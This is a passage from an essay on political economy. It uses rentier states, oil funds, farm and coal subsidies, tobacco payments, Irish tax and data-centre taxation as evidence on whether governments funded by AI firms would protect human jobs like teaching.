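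Herb traces Kuwait's parliament to 1961, when the country became independent and Iraq immediately claimed it. The emir needed his subjects' support, so he accepted an elected assembly. As in Oman, the ruler made concessions under threat, but Kuwaitis gained influence as well as money.

Emiratis kept their public jobs without a parliament like Kuwait's, so elections are not necessary to protect such jobs. Kuwait's parliament did change whose interests shaped the rest of the economy, but the result was not obviously better for its voters. The majority defended its salaries and remained almost wholly dependent on oil to pay them.

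Unlike Kuwait's private companies, AI firms would fund the protected sectors through their taxes, so human teachers on state salaries would have a strong reason to want those firms to prosper. Hertog (2013) argued that Gulf business could gain political autonomy only by making society depend on it, through taxes, jobs and investment opportunities for citizens, and he thought jobs mattered most. AI firms could offer taxes and shares but few jobs. If Hertog is right, they might remain politically vulnerable even while they funded the state, which would leave voters some power over them.

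### Attitudes to state support

Since the 1980s, theorists have worried that living on state patronage creates a "rentier mentality", in which citizens whose rewards do not depend on effort lose ambition at work and interest in politics. Hertog (2020), in *The rentier mentality, 30 years on*, checked this against several surveys from the Gulf, including an unpublished one on Saudis' attitudes to work. Many respondents showed such attitudes in their practical life choices, but unusually many also claimed to favour hard work, competition and a small state.

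Contrary to the prediction of political apathy, interest in politics was unusually high, but so were loyalty and confidence in the government. Hertog suggests that Gulf governments have taught patriotic and pro-business beliefs as abstract ideals. Respondents may also hesitate to criticise a monarchy to an interviewer, so their real loyalty could be lower than reported.

A state salary does not reliably make citizens approve of their government. According to Boston University, a survey of Saudis and Emiratis by Nimah Mazaheri and colleagues found that public employees rated the government more highly only if they worked in ministries, where jobs carry more prestige. Those who worked in other parts of government, such as the courts, were more likely to see waste and corruption at first hand.

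*Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) reports experiments in which Qataris had to choose between competing kinds of subsidy and public spending. Shared public goods did more than private patronage to uphold the bargain between citizens and state. This suggests that voters might defend human teaching in the town school as a service their own children use, and care much less about it as a source of salaries for other people.

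### Cuts when the money ran short

Oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to below $30 in early 2016. That September, the Saudi government cut ministers' salaries by 20% and withdrew many of the bonuses and allowances that made up a sizeable part of public employees' income. King Salman restored the bonuses and allowances the following April. Officials said the public finances had improved, but activists had also been calling for protests online.

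In January 2018, Saudi Arabia introduced a 5% value-added tax, and within days the king granted state employees a cost-of-living payment of 1,000 riyals a month. After the pandemic caused another collapse in oil prices, the government ended that payment in mid-2020 and tripled the tax to 15%. A household that spent all its money on taxed goods lost almost 9% of its buying power. Saudis kept their public jobs in both episodes, but the loss of income in 2020 lasted, and the tax was still 15% in 2025.

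The two cuts differed in several ways, so nobody can be sure why only one lasted. The first fell on state employees, who could easily see who had taken their money, while the second fell on everyone, including millions of foreigners, during a worldwide emergency. The crown prince had also become much more powerful by 2020. On Tilly's account of European history, a ruler who starts taxing his people should eventually have to offer them something in return. Saudi Arabia still has no elected legislature, though eight years is short by the standards of that history.

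Kuwaitis lost political influence in May 2024, when Emir Meshal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved parliament weeks after an election and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Earlier emirs had closed the assembly in 1976 and 1986, and each time it did not meet again for several years. With no parliament to block it, the government enacted a public debt law in March 2025 that let it borrow for the first time since 2017. It also extended a 15% profits tax to all large multinationals, which IMF (2025) staff welcomed. The government also revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it through marriage, threatening their claim to everything Kuwait reserves for citizens.

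For those who remained citizens, public employment outlived the parliament that had defended it. The 2025–26 budget set aside about 14.4 billion dinars for pay, 1.6% more than the year before, although the government expected oil revenue to fall, according to the financial portal Argaam. (Argaam puts the previous year's pay at 15.4% of GDP, half the IMF's share, but the sum in dinars fits the IMF's share much better.)

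Then Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route for Kuwait's oil, during its war with the United States and Israel. Half a year into the war, Kuwait's oil industry was largely paralysed, according to Arab News' *‘Biggest crisis for oil sector’* (2026). The fiscal year that ended on 31 March included only the first weeks of the closure, but oil revenue still came to just 13.58 billion dinars, less than the pay budget alone, and the deficit reached 7.1 billion, as Saeed reports in *Lower oil income widens Kuwait’s 2025-2026 fiscal gap*. Spending was 3.8% below plan, mainly because the government spent less on projects.

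The accounts show no sign of a cut in public jobs. Kuwait's projects often run late, so the underspending may not have been deliberate, but it reduced investment in the future economy while current employees kept their pay. In Zawya's *War losses put Kuwait budget under pressure*, Sadiq Al-Bassam, an accounting professor at Kuwait University, urged the finance ministry to concentrate instead on major projects because they would raise revenue later.

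Kuwait has so far avoided a harder choice because of its savings. Its government recently passed a law allowing it to borrow from the Future Generations Fund, according to *UAE, Oman finances strengthen as high oil prices offset regional conflict impact* (Khaleej Times, 2026). By the IMF's estimate, the state's investment authority held assets worth about 640% of GDP at the end of 2025, which would cover the public wage bill for some twenty years. With that much money, the government can keep its commitment to public employees at little immediate cost, so the war has not yet tested how far that commitment goes.

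Bahrain is closer to a real test because it has little saved and a heavy debt. Economists at the consultancy Capital Economics think it may need more money from its neighbours to avoid devaluing its currency. Devaluation would reduce what public employees' salaries could buy without eliminating any of their jobs.

### Norway's spending rule

Norway had competitive elections, a professional civil service and a broad income tax long before companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in 1969. The state now takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax and owns large stakes in the fields. It does not spend this money as it arrives. Parliament set up a fund in 1990 that invests the state's oil income abroad, and since 2001 governments have followed a rule that limits what they may take out to the fund's expected real return. They first put that return at 4% a year and lowered it to 3% in 2017:

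Yearly withdrawal ≈ 0.03 × Value of the fund

Norway's oil fund was worth around 20 trillion kroner in 2025, so the 3 percent spending rule allowed the government to withdraw about 600 billion, and withdrawals paid for roughly a quarter of its budget. If high prices bring in an extra 500 billion one year, the rule lets the government spend only about 15 billion more each year, so the finance minister gains little from favouring the oil industry over everyone else. Most of the budget still comes from taxes on Norwegians' work and spending, so the ministry has the kind of stake in their prosperity that Olson described.

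Norwegians have kept their income, jobs and influence. About three in ten workers are in public employment, many of them in schools and hospitals, and they answer to governments that voters regularly replace. The fund's 3% withdrawal rule may not deserve the credit, because it is only a guideline that the main parties accept. Withdrawals went above 3% during the pandemic, and the government later brought them back down. A country that could agree on such restraint might have treated its people well even without a fund.

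The fund's contribution to the budget has grown from almost nothing to a quarter within a generation. If the fund kept outgrowing the economy, a future parliament could, without breaking the rule, be tempted to offer voters large tax cuts, and the ministry would then have less of a stake in their work.

### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, Alaskans amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of oil royalties into a savings fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund. With oil money plentiful, the legislature repealed the state income tax in 1980. In 1982, the state began paying every resident an equal yearly dividend, and it soon set the amount by a formula tied to the fund's earnings. For decades, oil supplied most of the money that the legislature could freely spend.

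When the oil price fell, Alaska had a deficit of several billion dollars and no income tax to raise. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The state supreme court upheld his veto the next year, ruling that the legislature had to approve the dividend annually like any other spending, despite the formula in state law. The constitution protected the money in the fund but not the payments to residents.

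Since 2018, the legislature has also used the fund's earnings to pay for ordinary government, so lawmakers must now weigh the dividend against schools, police and ferries in every budget. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising to pay the dividend in full. In 2019 he vetoed hundreds of millions of dollars of other spending, including a large part of the state university's funding, but backed down on much of it after a public outcry and the start of a recall campaign. The dividend has varied with politics and the oil price. It was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025.

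Alaskans could vote the whole time but still lost a large part of a dividend that almost everyone received. Some voters preferred a full dividend, others preferred services, and few wanted an income tax that could have paid for both. Adding $1,000 to each resident's dividend costs the state around $600 million, about half of what it gives its school districts in a normal year. In an AI-funded state, a popular cash allowance might therefore threaten human teachers more than an indifferent finance ministry would.

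Alaska's dispute stayed in the courts and at the ballot box, but cutting such payments might be more dangerous elsewhere. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) conclude that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict but transferring a small share can trigger it. They find that direct payments to people prevent conflict most effectively, while transfers to local governments allow the highest consumption.

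### How much a handful of cases can prove

Governments funded from outside do not always neglect their people, as Oman shows, or always look after them, as Equatorial Guinea shows. So few cases cannot show how often each outcome occurs. Researchers also choose cases partly because they are striking, and the six Gulf monarchies are hardly independent cases, since they share a region, a religion, an alliance with the United States and a habit of copying one another. The regressions on oil and democracy cover many more countries, but they do not measure protected jobs.

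The two democracies also had unusual advantages. Alaska's residents pay federal income tax and rely on the federal government for defense and pensions, so their state government never had sole responsibility for them. Norway draws only a quarter of its budget from its fund. None of these places combines an old democracy, a national budget that comes mostly from one source other than taxes on citizens, and a protected sector whose extra cost keeps rising.

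Gulf governments also protect jobs for a different reason, which is mainly to share the oil money with citizens. If a cheaper way of sharing it appeared, such as Hertog's wage supplements, they could adopt it without giving up anything they valued. Parents who want their children to learn from people would not accept a cash payment to the teachers as a substitute. Protection for human teaching has supporters that the Kuwaiti civil service lacks, but abandoning it by accident would do more harm, because a country that stopped training teachers would need years to replace them.

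Kuwait could have offered a cleaner comparison than any of these, because its oil and most of its citizens stayed the same when the parliament closed. A sharp cut in public hiring while the government was still rich would have been good evidence that elected members had been protecting the jobs. But the war began less than two years after the closure of parliament, and any cut the government makes now could just as easily result from the closure of the strait.

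## How governments have treated shrinking sectors

Kuwait and Saudi Arabia use oil money to protect their citizens' jobs, though the oil industry employs few citizens. Democracies that tax their own people have also paid to support declining industries, and farming is the longest-running example. Farming once supplied much of national income and now supplies around 1% of it in most rich countries, yet farmers still receive support. This suggests that governments don't defend only the sectors that fund them.

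### Farming after industrialisation

Governments of poor countries have often taxed farmers instead of supporting them. Anderson (2012), in *Policy Responses to Changing Perceptions of the Role of Agriculture in Development*, explains that these governments taxed farm exports and shielded manufacturers from imports because development economists once thought farmers contributed little to growth. East Asian governments were the first to change course. Anderson and Hayami (1986), in *The political economy of agricultural protection*, gave the classic account of how support for farmers there grew as industry overtook farming. Zietz and Valdes describe the growth of farm protection in South Korea and Taiwan as unprecedented. A World Bank project later measured farm policy in 75 countries over more than fifty years and found the same shift from taxing farmers to supporting them as countries grew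 richer, though it was harder to see in African countries that stayed poor.

According to Rapp (2000), in *Advanced Economic Development, International Trade, and Farmers*, Japan protected its rice growers more as it industrialised, and banned all rice imports after 1967. He notes that this fits a leading theory of trade politics, in which farmers gain political influence as agriculture's share of national income falls. The ban ended in 1993, when Japan agreed in world trade talks to reopen its market. At first, it had to admit foreign rice equal to only 4% of its consumption.

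The usual measure of this support is the share of farmers' receipts that comes from government policy. For a crop whose price the government props up with tariffs or import limits, the share is

Support share = (Domestic price − World price) / Domestic price

If government support raises a crop's domestic price to twice the world price, that support provides 50% of growers' receipts, and at five times the world price it provides 80%. Support provided about 80% of rice growers' receipts in rich countries in 1986, according to the OECD's *Overview of agricultural policies and support* (2025).

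Across OECD members, government support for farmers fell from an average of 28% of farm receipts in 2000–02 to 13% in 2022–24. The latest figures are 32% for Japan, 16.4% for the EU and 7.0% for the United States, according to the trade article *Government support for Canadian farmers has plummeted* (2025). The OECD's *Agricultural Policy Monitoring and Evaluation 2021* (2021) had put Japan between 40% and 60%. Some of Japan's fall since then is probably due to a weaker yen rather than policy, because a weaker yen raises the world price of food in yen and so narrows the gap between domestic and world prices, which the OECD counts as support.

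The fall in farm support since 2000 is weak evidence that a sector loses protection once it stops mattering, because farming was already a tiny part of rich economies by then. The OECD attributes much of the fall in support for rice, milk and sugar to trade negotiations and reforms, and adds that the value of farm output has grown faster than the subsidies. Support still makes up 40 to 49% of farmers' receipts in Switzerland, Iceland, Norway and South Korea, all rich countries with small farm sectors. China raised its share from 5% to 13% as it industrialised over the same period, which fits the older East Asian pattern.

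Governments spend a small share of national income on supporting agriculture. In the 54 countries that the OECD tracks, total support fell from 1.1% of GDP in 2000–02 to 0.89% in 2022–24, although the dollar amount, $842 billion a year, was higher than before the pandemic.

### Farm incomes and farm jobs

Farm support did not keep people working on farms. About 41% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900 and about 2% in 2000. Japan's share fell from nearly a third in 1960 to around 3% today, even though its government protected rice more heavily than almost any other. Governments supported the incomes of the remaining farmers while allowing machines to replace the workers who left. Some also helped pay for the machines. For example, a 2024 Japanese law gives farmers financial incentives to invest in labour-saving technology, according to the OECD's *Developments in agricultural policies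 and support by country* (2025).

Unlike farm subsidies, protections for human teachers would exist to keep people doing the work. The comparable farm policy would have been a subsidy for ploughing with horses, which hardly any government has kept up. Farming therefore shows that governments will keep paying a group whose economic importance has collapsed, but it is much weaker evidence that they will keep paying for an old way of working.

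In 2022–24, only 17% of support to farmers required them to comply with existing rules on matters such as the environment and animal welfare, and another 5% paid for environmental practices beyond the legal minimum. A tariff raises the price for every farmer who sells the crop, so governments cannot attach conditions to that support. Similarly, if governments protected human-run schools only by keeping fees high, AI schools would collect the high fees too.

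Some of the support for a sector also goes to people outside it. OECD economists estimated that only a quarter of government spending on subsidies for farm inputs, such as fertiliser and fuel, becomes extra income for farmers, because suppliers and others capture much of the rest.

### Small groups and scattered losers

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the best-known explanation of why small groups can win so much. Consumers and taxpayers each have too little at stake to organise, but members of a small group may each gain enough to justify the effort, and they can see who is shirking. The textbook chapter *The Political Economy of Protection* considers strength of feeling as well as money, noting that politicians often reward a minority with strong convictions when each member of the majority loses only a little.

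Anderson and Tyers drew on Olson's work to explain the long rise in farm protection. The arithmetic is simple. If farmers are a fraction f of the population and each receives a subsidy b, everyone else pays

Cost per non-farmer = b × f / (1 − f)

Paying each farmer $10,000 costs each non-farmer an average of $6,667 when farmers are 40% of the population and $204 when they are 2%. As the farm sector shrank, the same payment per farmer cost each non-farmer less, and there were fewer farmers to organise.

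Protected teachers would not benefit in the same way, because a country that wants one human teacher for every fifteen pupils will need about as many teachers in forty years as it does now. The cost of employing them falls relative to public revenue only if revenue grows faster than teachers' pay, as in the worked example of the growing AI-run economy. Teachers would also be too numerous to be one of Olson's small groups, so they would have to rely on what large groups use, such as a union that offers its members legal help and insurance as well as lobbying.

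*Japan's Agricultural Policy and Protection Growth* attributes the demand for protection to the speed of change. Industry grew so fast that villages emptied and farm incomes fell behind city wages, so farmers lobbied to shift part of that cost onto the public. *PE of Structural Change* (2026) observes more generally that incumbent firms and workers tend to resist being replaced by newcomers. AI could threaten many occupations at once, however, and they would compete with one another for protection, whereas Japanese farmers faced few such rivals.

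Farmers also benefited from electoral rules and legislative alliances. Japan was slow to redraw its constituencies as people moved to the cities, and in the 1972 election a vote in the most over-represented district counted for almost five times as much as one in the most under-represented. In the United States, each state elects two senators whatever its population. Since 1973 Congress has also usually renewed farm subsidies in the same bill as food aid for poor households, which gave urban members a reason to vote for both. That alliance has weakened, and a 2025 law cut food aid sharply while raising farm support.

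Public sentiment also matters, and governments increasingly express it as a concern for security. Japan made food security a core principle when it revised its basic farm law, and Norway aims to produce half of its own food. Neither aim depends on how much tax farmers pay. Teachers could similarly argue that a country needs people who can run a school if an AI supplier fails, raises its prices or falls under foreign control.

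The public tolerates protection until its cost becomes visible. Two thirds of the support the OECD counts as going to farm producers comes in forms such as higher prices and payments for output. The part delivered through higher prices, $334 billion a year, never appears in a budget as spending. Japanese shoppers noticed the cost in 2025, when the price of rice roughly doubled within a year. The farm minister had to resign after remarking that he never bought rice because supporters gave him so much. A ban on AI teaching would also hide its cost until parents heard what schools across the border paid.

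### Models of decline

Economists disagree about what happens to protection as an industry shrinks. They often start from a moral explanation. People whose skills or equipment are useless elsewhere cannot buy private insurance against the collapse of their industry, so the government protects them as a form of insurance, or because it thinks it unfair for them to bear the whole loss.

Hillman (2008), in *Declining Industries and Political-Support Protectionist Motives*, a reprint of an article from 1982, asks instead what a government would do if it cared only about political support. Producers reward it for high prices and consumers punish it for them. A stripped-down version, simpler than Hillman's own, has the government setting the domestic price p between the price producers are used to, p₀, and the world price, w:

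p = (A × p₀ + B × w) / (A + B)

Suppose the world price of a good drops from 100 to 60, and the government sets the domestic price by weighing producers' displeasure against consumers'. If it weighs them equally, it lets the domestic price fall to 80. If it gives producers only a third as much weight as consumers, the price falls to 70. Protection limits the fall in both cases, but the industry keeps shrinking.

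Cassing and Hillman (1986), in *Shifting Comparative Advantage and Senescent Industry Collapse*, add a feedback between protection and employment. An industry's political influence depends partly on how many people it employs, which depends partly on its protection. Suppose that employment in thousands equals the world price plus the tariff, and that the government grants a tariff of 30 as long as the industry employs at least 40,000 people. With a world price of 60, the industry employs 90,000. As the price falls to 10, employment declines steadily to 40,000. At a price of 9, employment would be 39,000 even with the tariff, so the government drops the tariff and employment collapses to 9,000. A recovery to 10 would not bring the tariff back, because without it the industry employs 40,000 people only when the price reaches 40. Cassing and Hillman's own model has smoother curves, but the industry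 can still collapse suddenly after years of gradual decline.

Brainard and Verdier (1997), in *The political economy of declining industries*, reach a more reassuring result for protected workers. In their model, leaving an industry is costly and takes time. Protection slows the exit, so the industry stays larger than it otherwise would and can lobby for more protection in the next period. It shrinks ever more slowly and never fully adjusts. Brainard and Verdier find that the collapse Cassing and Hillman describe requires special conditions, such as a fixed cost of lobbying that a small industry can no longer afford.

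A protected human sector has different prospects under these models. Under Brainard and Verdier's assumptions, the best defence is to keep recruiting, because every new teacher adds to the lobby that will defend the next budget. The Gulf governments that stopped hiring young citizens did the opposite. Under Cassing and Hillman's assumptions, a ministry that let teacher numbers fall gradually could see little political change for years and then lose all of the sector's protection within one parliament.

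Richard Baldwin and Frédéric Robert-Nicoud argued in 2007 that growing industries lobby less than declining ones because new firms enter and compete away the gains. In a declining industry, no new firms want to enter, so existing firms keep what they win. By this reasoning, AI tutoring companies opposed to protection would lobby weakly if anyone could start one, but harder if only a few firms had the computing power.

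### New Zealand's farmers in 1984

New Zealand dropped nearly all of its farm support within a few years. It had built up subsidies after Britain joined the European Economic Community in 1973 and bought less of its meat and butter. From 1978, the government also guaranteed farmers minimum prices. By 1984, government support made up about a third of farm receipts. A Labour government took office that July amid a currency crisis and a large budget deficit, and it ended the price guarantees and most other farm subsidies. Support is now below 1% of receipts.

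New Zealand's Labour government cut support for farmers mainly because of the budget. Labour drew most of its votes from the towns, which made the decision easier. Farm products made up more than half of the country's goods exports, and no other industry was large enough to support farming in the way that Japan could tax car makers and city workers to support its farmers. Many farm leaders accepted the cuts because the government was also reducing the protection of manufacturers, which had raised the prices farmers paid for goods. Around 1% of farmers had to sell their farms, far fewer than people had feared, though land prices fell and many families went through hard years.

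A state with abundant AI revenue would be closer to Japan than to New Zealand, since it would have a large sector to draw money from. New Zealand is a better guide to a country whose AI profits go abroad, where the government would have to pay to protect human-run sectors without revenue from those profits.

### Coal in Britain and Germany

British coal mining employed about 700,000 people in the mid-1950s and about 180,000 in early 1984. Governments of both parties had closed pits throughout that time, usually with the union's reluctant consent. A miners' strike had helped bring down a Conservative government in 1974. In March 1984 the state-owned coal board announced plans to close about twenty pits. The miners struck for a year and lost. When the government sold the industry a decade later, fewer than twenty deep mines remained, and the last one closed in 2015.

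The board's losses gave Margaret Thatcher's government a motive, but earlier governments had covered similar losses. Most mining seats elected Labour members, so her party had few votes to lose there. The change was that the miners could no longer stop the country. Coal still produced most of Britain's electricity, but ministers had built up large stocks at the power stations before the strike, utilities burned more oil, and many Nottinghamshire miners kept working, so the power stayed on. Cheap North Sea gas later removed most of the remaining demand for coal. The sequence resembles Cassing and Hillman's, with three decades of gradual decline and then a collapse, but the threshold depended less on the number of miners than on whether the government could get through a winter without them.

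Germany's hard-coal mines employed around 600,000 people in 1957, but imported coal and oil undercut them soon afterwards. From the 1970s, electricity customers paid a surcharge that subsidised German coal. The constitutional court struck down the surcharge in 1994, so the subsidy moved into the federal budget, where it competed with other spending. In 2007 the federal government, the two mining states, the company and the union agreed to end it by 2018, and EU rules on state aid later set the same deadline. The last mine, Prosper-Haniel in Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

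Germany took sixty years to close its hard coal mines, largely because of the miners' political influence. Their representatives had held half the seats on the mining companies' supervisory boards since 1951, and most miners lived and voted in North Rhine-Westphalia, the country's most populous state. No miner was dismissed against his will, because older miners took early retirement and younger ones moved to other work. The mines had lost their strategic value long before, when cheap imports became easy to get, so money and European law determined only when they closed.

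Geographic concentration helped the miners in both countries while it lasted. Barber (2014), in *The Political Economy of Decline*, argues that an industry concentrated in one place produces an electorate that agrees on supporting established local firms. Teachers live everywhere, so they would not dominate any district, but every legislator would have some of them as constituents, along with many more parents.

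### The EU's farm budget after 2027

The EU is now arguing over how much of its budget to reserve for farmers. The current seven-year budget gives the Common Agricultural Policy about €387 billion, roughly a third of the total, down from about 70% around 1980. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed a budget of nearly €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034 that would merge farm spending into a single fund for each country, with about €300 billion guaranteed for farmers' incomes. Governments could add more from the rest of their allocation, but farm ministers would have to compete with other ministers for it.

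Farmers drove tractors into Brussels that December. The following month, while seeking support for a trade agreement with the four South American countries of the Mercosur bloc, the Commission offered governments early access to about €45 billion that they could spend on farming. Earlier protests had also brought concessions. In 2024 the EU loosened the environmental conditions attached to farm payments, and both of Belgium's main regions set up task forces to simplify the paperwork.

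The pressure on farm funding comes from rival claims on the EU budget, mainly defence and the repayment of money the EU borrowed during the pandemic. Nobody in this dispute proposes to cut farmers off because they pay little tax. The guaranteed sum matters most, because without it farmers would have to win their funding again from each of the 27 national governments. Human-run schools would be in the same position if a government moved their funding into a general allowance for public services.

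### Do voters want jobs kept for people?

Farmers were organised and the public was fond of them, so it matters whether voters feel similarly about human work in general. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 71% said they were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. But someone can fear unemployment and still prefer an AI accountant, so the poll doesn't show whether voters are fond of human work itself.

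In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults whether AI should take over particular occupations, covering 940 in all. Respondents supported automating about 30% of the occupations with AI's current abilities, and 58% if AI did the job better than people and at lower cost. For about 12%, including caregiving, therapy and religious leadership, most respondents objected on moral grounds however well the AI performed.

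Much of the apparent attachment to human workers is doubt about the machines, and it fades once people suppose that the machines are better. This weakens the shield for teaching unless teaching is among the few occupations where people's objection is moral. The survey also asked people only to imagine superior AI. Their opinions could move in either direction after ten years of living with AI tutors.

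The Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults in June 2025 whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various activities. For advising people about their faith in God, 73% chose no role, and about two thirds said the same of judging whether two people could fall in love. Far fewer objected to AI forecasting the weather or looking for new medicines. These answers suggest that people want to keep AI out of close personal relationships more than out of skilled work, which might protect kindergarten teachers better than algebra teachers. The survey didn't ask how much extra tax people would pay to keep a person in the job, and farmers' experience suggests that voters are most generous when they don't see the cost.

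### Farmers' other sources of strength

Farmers also had resources that few other protected workers would have. They owned land, which kept its value even as their labour became less valuable, and much of the support raised its price. They could block a motorway with tractors. British miners lost their influence when the government found a way to manage without them, and AI tutors would let governments manage without teachers from the start.

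Even so, farmers had little influence outside their own sector, including over the industries that were replacing them as the main source of national income. They could defend a tariff or a payment per hectare, and the money helped fund further lobbying. Japanese rice growers kept foreign rice out for a quarter of a century but did not decide what car makers built or where they invested, and European farmers could not stop the EU from signing the Mercosur agreement in January 2026. Teachers with secure salaries could likewise keep their classrooms in a country where AI firms and a few ministries decided almost everything else.

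## Governments that depend on one industry's taxes

Farmers and miners kept their support for decades after they stopped supplying much public money. By contrast, some governments get a large part of their budget from one industry, and their residents sometimes want things that the industry doesn't. In a few places that industry is now AI, or the chips and buildings it runs on. These governments' decisions are direct evidence on whether a government's interests follow its revenue, the third link in the argument.

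### Tobacco payments and a court bond

In 1998 the largest American cigarette makers settled with 46 states over the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to make annual payments indefinitely, worth about $206 billion over the first 25 years. Because the payments shrink when cigarette sales fall, the states gained a financial interest in continued smoking.

In March 2003 an Illinois judge found that Philip Morris had misled smokers into thinking "light" cigarettes were safer, and awarded them $10.1 billion. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond guaranteeing that the smokers would be paid if it lost. Philip Morris then warned the states that it was "presently uncertain" whether it would make its next settlement payment of $2.6 billion to them, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General (2003).

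The attorneys general of 37 states asked Byron to reduce the bond to a level that would "avoid any adverse effect on payments to the states" while still protecting Illinois consumers. He reduced it to $6.8 billion, of which only $800 million was cash, in quarterly instalments. Washington's attorney general, who had supported the request, said the new bond balanced both interests.

The payment equaled only about half of one percent of the around $550 billion the states collected in taxes that year. But it was due within days, many states had already budgeted for it, and the states faced combined deficits of more than $100 billion.

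The amount of money a state stood to lose did not determine whether it backed Philip Morris. California stood to lose the most, $330.7 million, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *37 Attorneys General Back Philip Morris*. It was also counting on $4.5 billion from selling bonds backed by future tobacco payments. Yet California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* lists California among the states that did not join the brief.

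Not everyone believed Philip Morris's warning. Jeffrey Harris, an economist who testified for the smokers, said the company could raise its prices to pay for the bond, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philip Morris May Not Have to Post a $12-Billion Bond*. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids accused the company of trying to "bully and blackmail the states". The states threatened to sue if the money didn't arrive.

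The smokers contested the smaller bond, but it made no difference to what they received because the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the whole award in 2005. The settlement also did not lead the states to defend smoking. Most later raised their cigarette taxes, many banned smoking in bars and restaurants, and Americans bought fewer than half as many cigarettes in 2018 as in 1998. States spent only a few percent of the settlement money on discouraging smoking, but this looks more like neglect than hostility to public health.

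### Ireland and its three largest taxpayers

Corporation tax brought in 29% of all Irish tax revenue in 2024, compared with about 12% in the average OECD country, according to Reuters' *Corporate tax set for further short-term boost, fiscal watchdog says*. Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid 46% of it, about €13 billion, according to The Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026). These three companies therefore supplied roughly 13% of the country's tax revenue. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council (2026), the state's budget watchdog, found that the ten largest corporate taxpayers paid 59% of corporation tax in 2024, up from 32% in 2008.

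In 2016 the European Commission decided that Ireland had given Apple illegal state aid through tax rulings that let it pay almost no tax on most of its European profits. It ordered Ireland to collect €13 billion, nearly twice the country's annual corporation tax at the time. The Irish government and Apple both appealed. They won in 2020, but the EU's highest court ruled against them in September 2024, and Ireland has since collected the money.

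Ireland seemed to put its largest taxpayers ahead of its residents when it went to court to avoid receiving €13 billion in tax. Ministers argued that they were defending the country's right to set its own taxes and its reputation for keeping its word to investors. Annual corporation tax receipts rose from around €7 billion in 2016 to €32.9 billion in 2025, an increase of about twice the disputed sum. If even a modest part of that growth depended on investors' trust, the appeal paid for itself. But receipts kept rising after Ireland lost, so the companies may have cared less about the case than ministers feared.

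Ireland also held out in 2021 against a global minimum tax of 15% on large companies, above its own rate of 12.5%. It gave in that October, after negotiators dropped the words "at least" from the proposed rate. Other governments, not Irish voters, forced the change by agreeing to tax the difference themselves if Ireland refused. The higher rate should increase receipts from 2026, according to Echo Live's *Two companies contribute almost 40% of corporation tax, watchdog says*.

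### Data centres in Loudoun County

Loudoun County, outside Washington, has more data centres than almost anywhere else in the world. The county taxes the computers inside them every year, at $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and the industry now provides 38% of the county's general fund revenue, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. Because data centres employ few people once they are running, the county is closer than any other case here to a government funded by an AI-run economy.

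Residents complained about noise, power lines and windowless buildings next to their homes. In March 2025 the county's Board of Supervisors ended the rule that let companies build data centres in some zones without its approval. New data centres now need public hearings and a board vote. The county made this change even though it depends more on the industry's taxes than any other government in this group.

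The vote is weaker evidence than it first appears. It closed no existing data centres, which are expensive to move, so the county risked only future growth. Owners of existing sites may have gained, since they face fewer new competitors for land and power.

Residents have also received much of the money. The county's 2027 fiscal year budget includes another $105 million for public schools, according to slides by the Loudoun Coalition, a residents' group (*FY 2027 Budget Overview*, 2026). The Blue Ridge Leader reported that the board also cut the tax on cars but left the rate on data-centre equipment unchanged. Taxes on computers already help pay human teachers in Loudoun. The arrangement is popular, but residents have not yet had to choose between human teachers and cheaper AI tutors.

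County spending has come to rely on the industry's growth. Departmental budgets grew 8% a year between 2018 and 2022 and 10% a year between 2023 and 2027. Computers lose value quickly, so revenue would fall within a few years if owners stopped replacing them.

### Tax exemptions for data centres

Loudoun can tax data centres heavily partly because the state of Virginia exempts their equipment from sales tax. The exemption saved the industry roughly $930 million in the 2023 fiscal year. More than thirty American states offer similar exemptions.

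Competition leads states to waive sales tax on the computers that operators buy. Suppose an operator plans to buy $3 billion of computers and could build equally well in either of two states, each with a 6% sales tax. The tax would be $180 million. A state that waives it gives up nothing if the operator would otherwise have built in the other state, so both states waive it. The operator builds what it had already planned, and neither state collects the $180 million. The exemption can still be sensible for one state acting alone. Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that about 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without it.

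Virginia's Senate wanted to end the exemption in 2026. Legislators compromised by keeping it but taxing data centres 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to Burke Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. The tax should raise up to $600 million a year for state services, including help with school budgets in Fairfax County.

In the illustration above, a data centre with $3 billion of computers might draw 100 megawatts. Running all year, it would use 876 million kilowatt-hours and pay about $9.6 million in the new tax. If it replaced its computers every five years, the exemption would save it $36 million a year, nearly four times as much. The most computer-heavy sites, which are the ones AI companies build, would therefore still save much more from the exemption than they paid in the new tax.

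Here too, dependence on the industry's taxes did not determine which side people took. The Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment* backed repeal, although Loudoun had more to lose than any other county if the industry moved away. *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry*, by Howard, the head of the county's chamber of commerce, opposed even the electricity tax.

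Tax exemptions can leave an industry with political influence even when it contributes little to the budget. A legislator who expects a data centre to bring construction jobs and local revenue may defend it as firmly as if it paid full tax. A government could then have a reason to protect AI firms without ever receiving the money to pay for human-run schools.

### California's income tax and the AI boom

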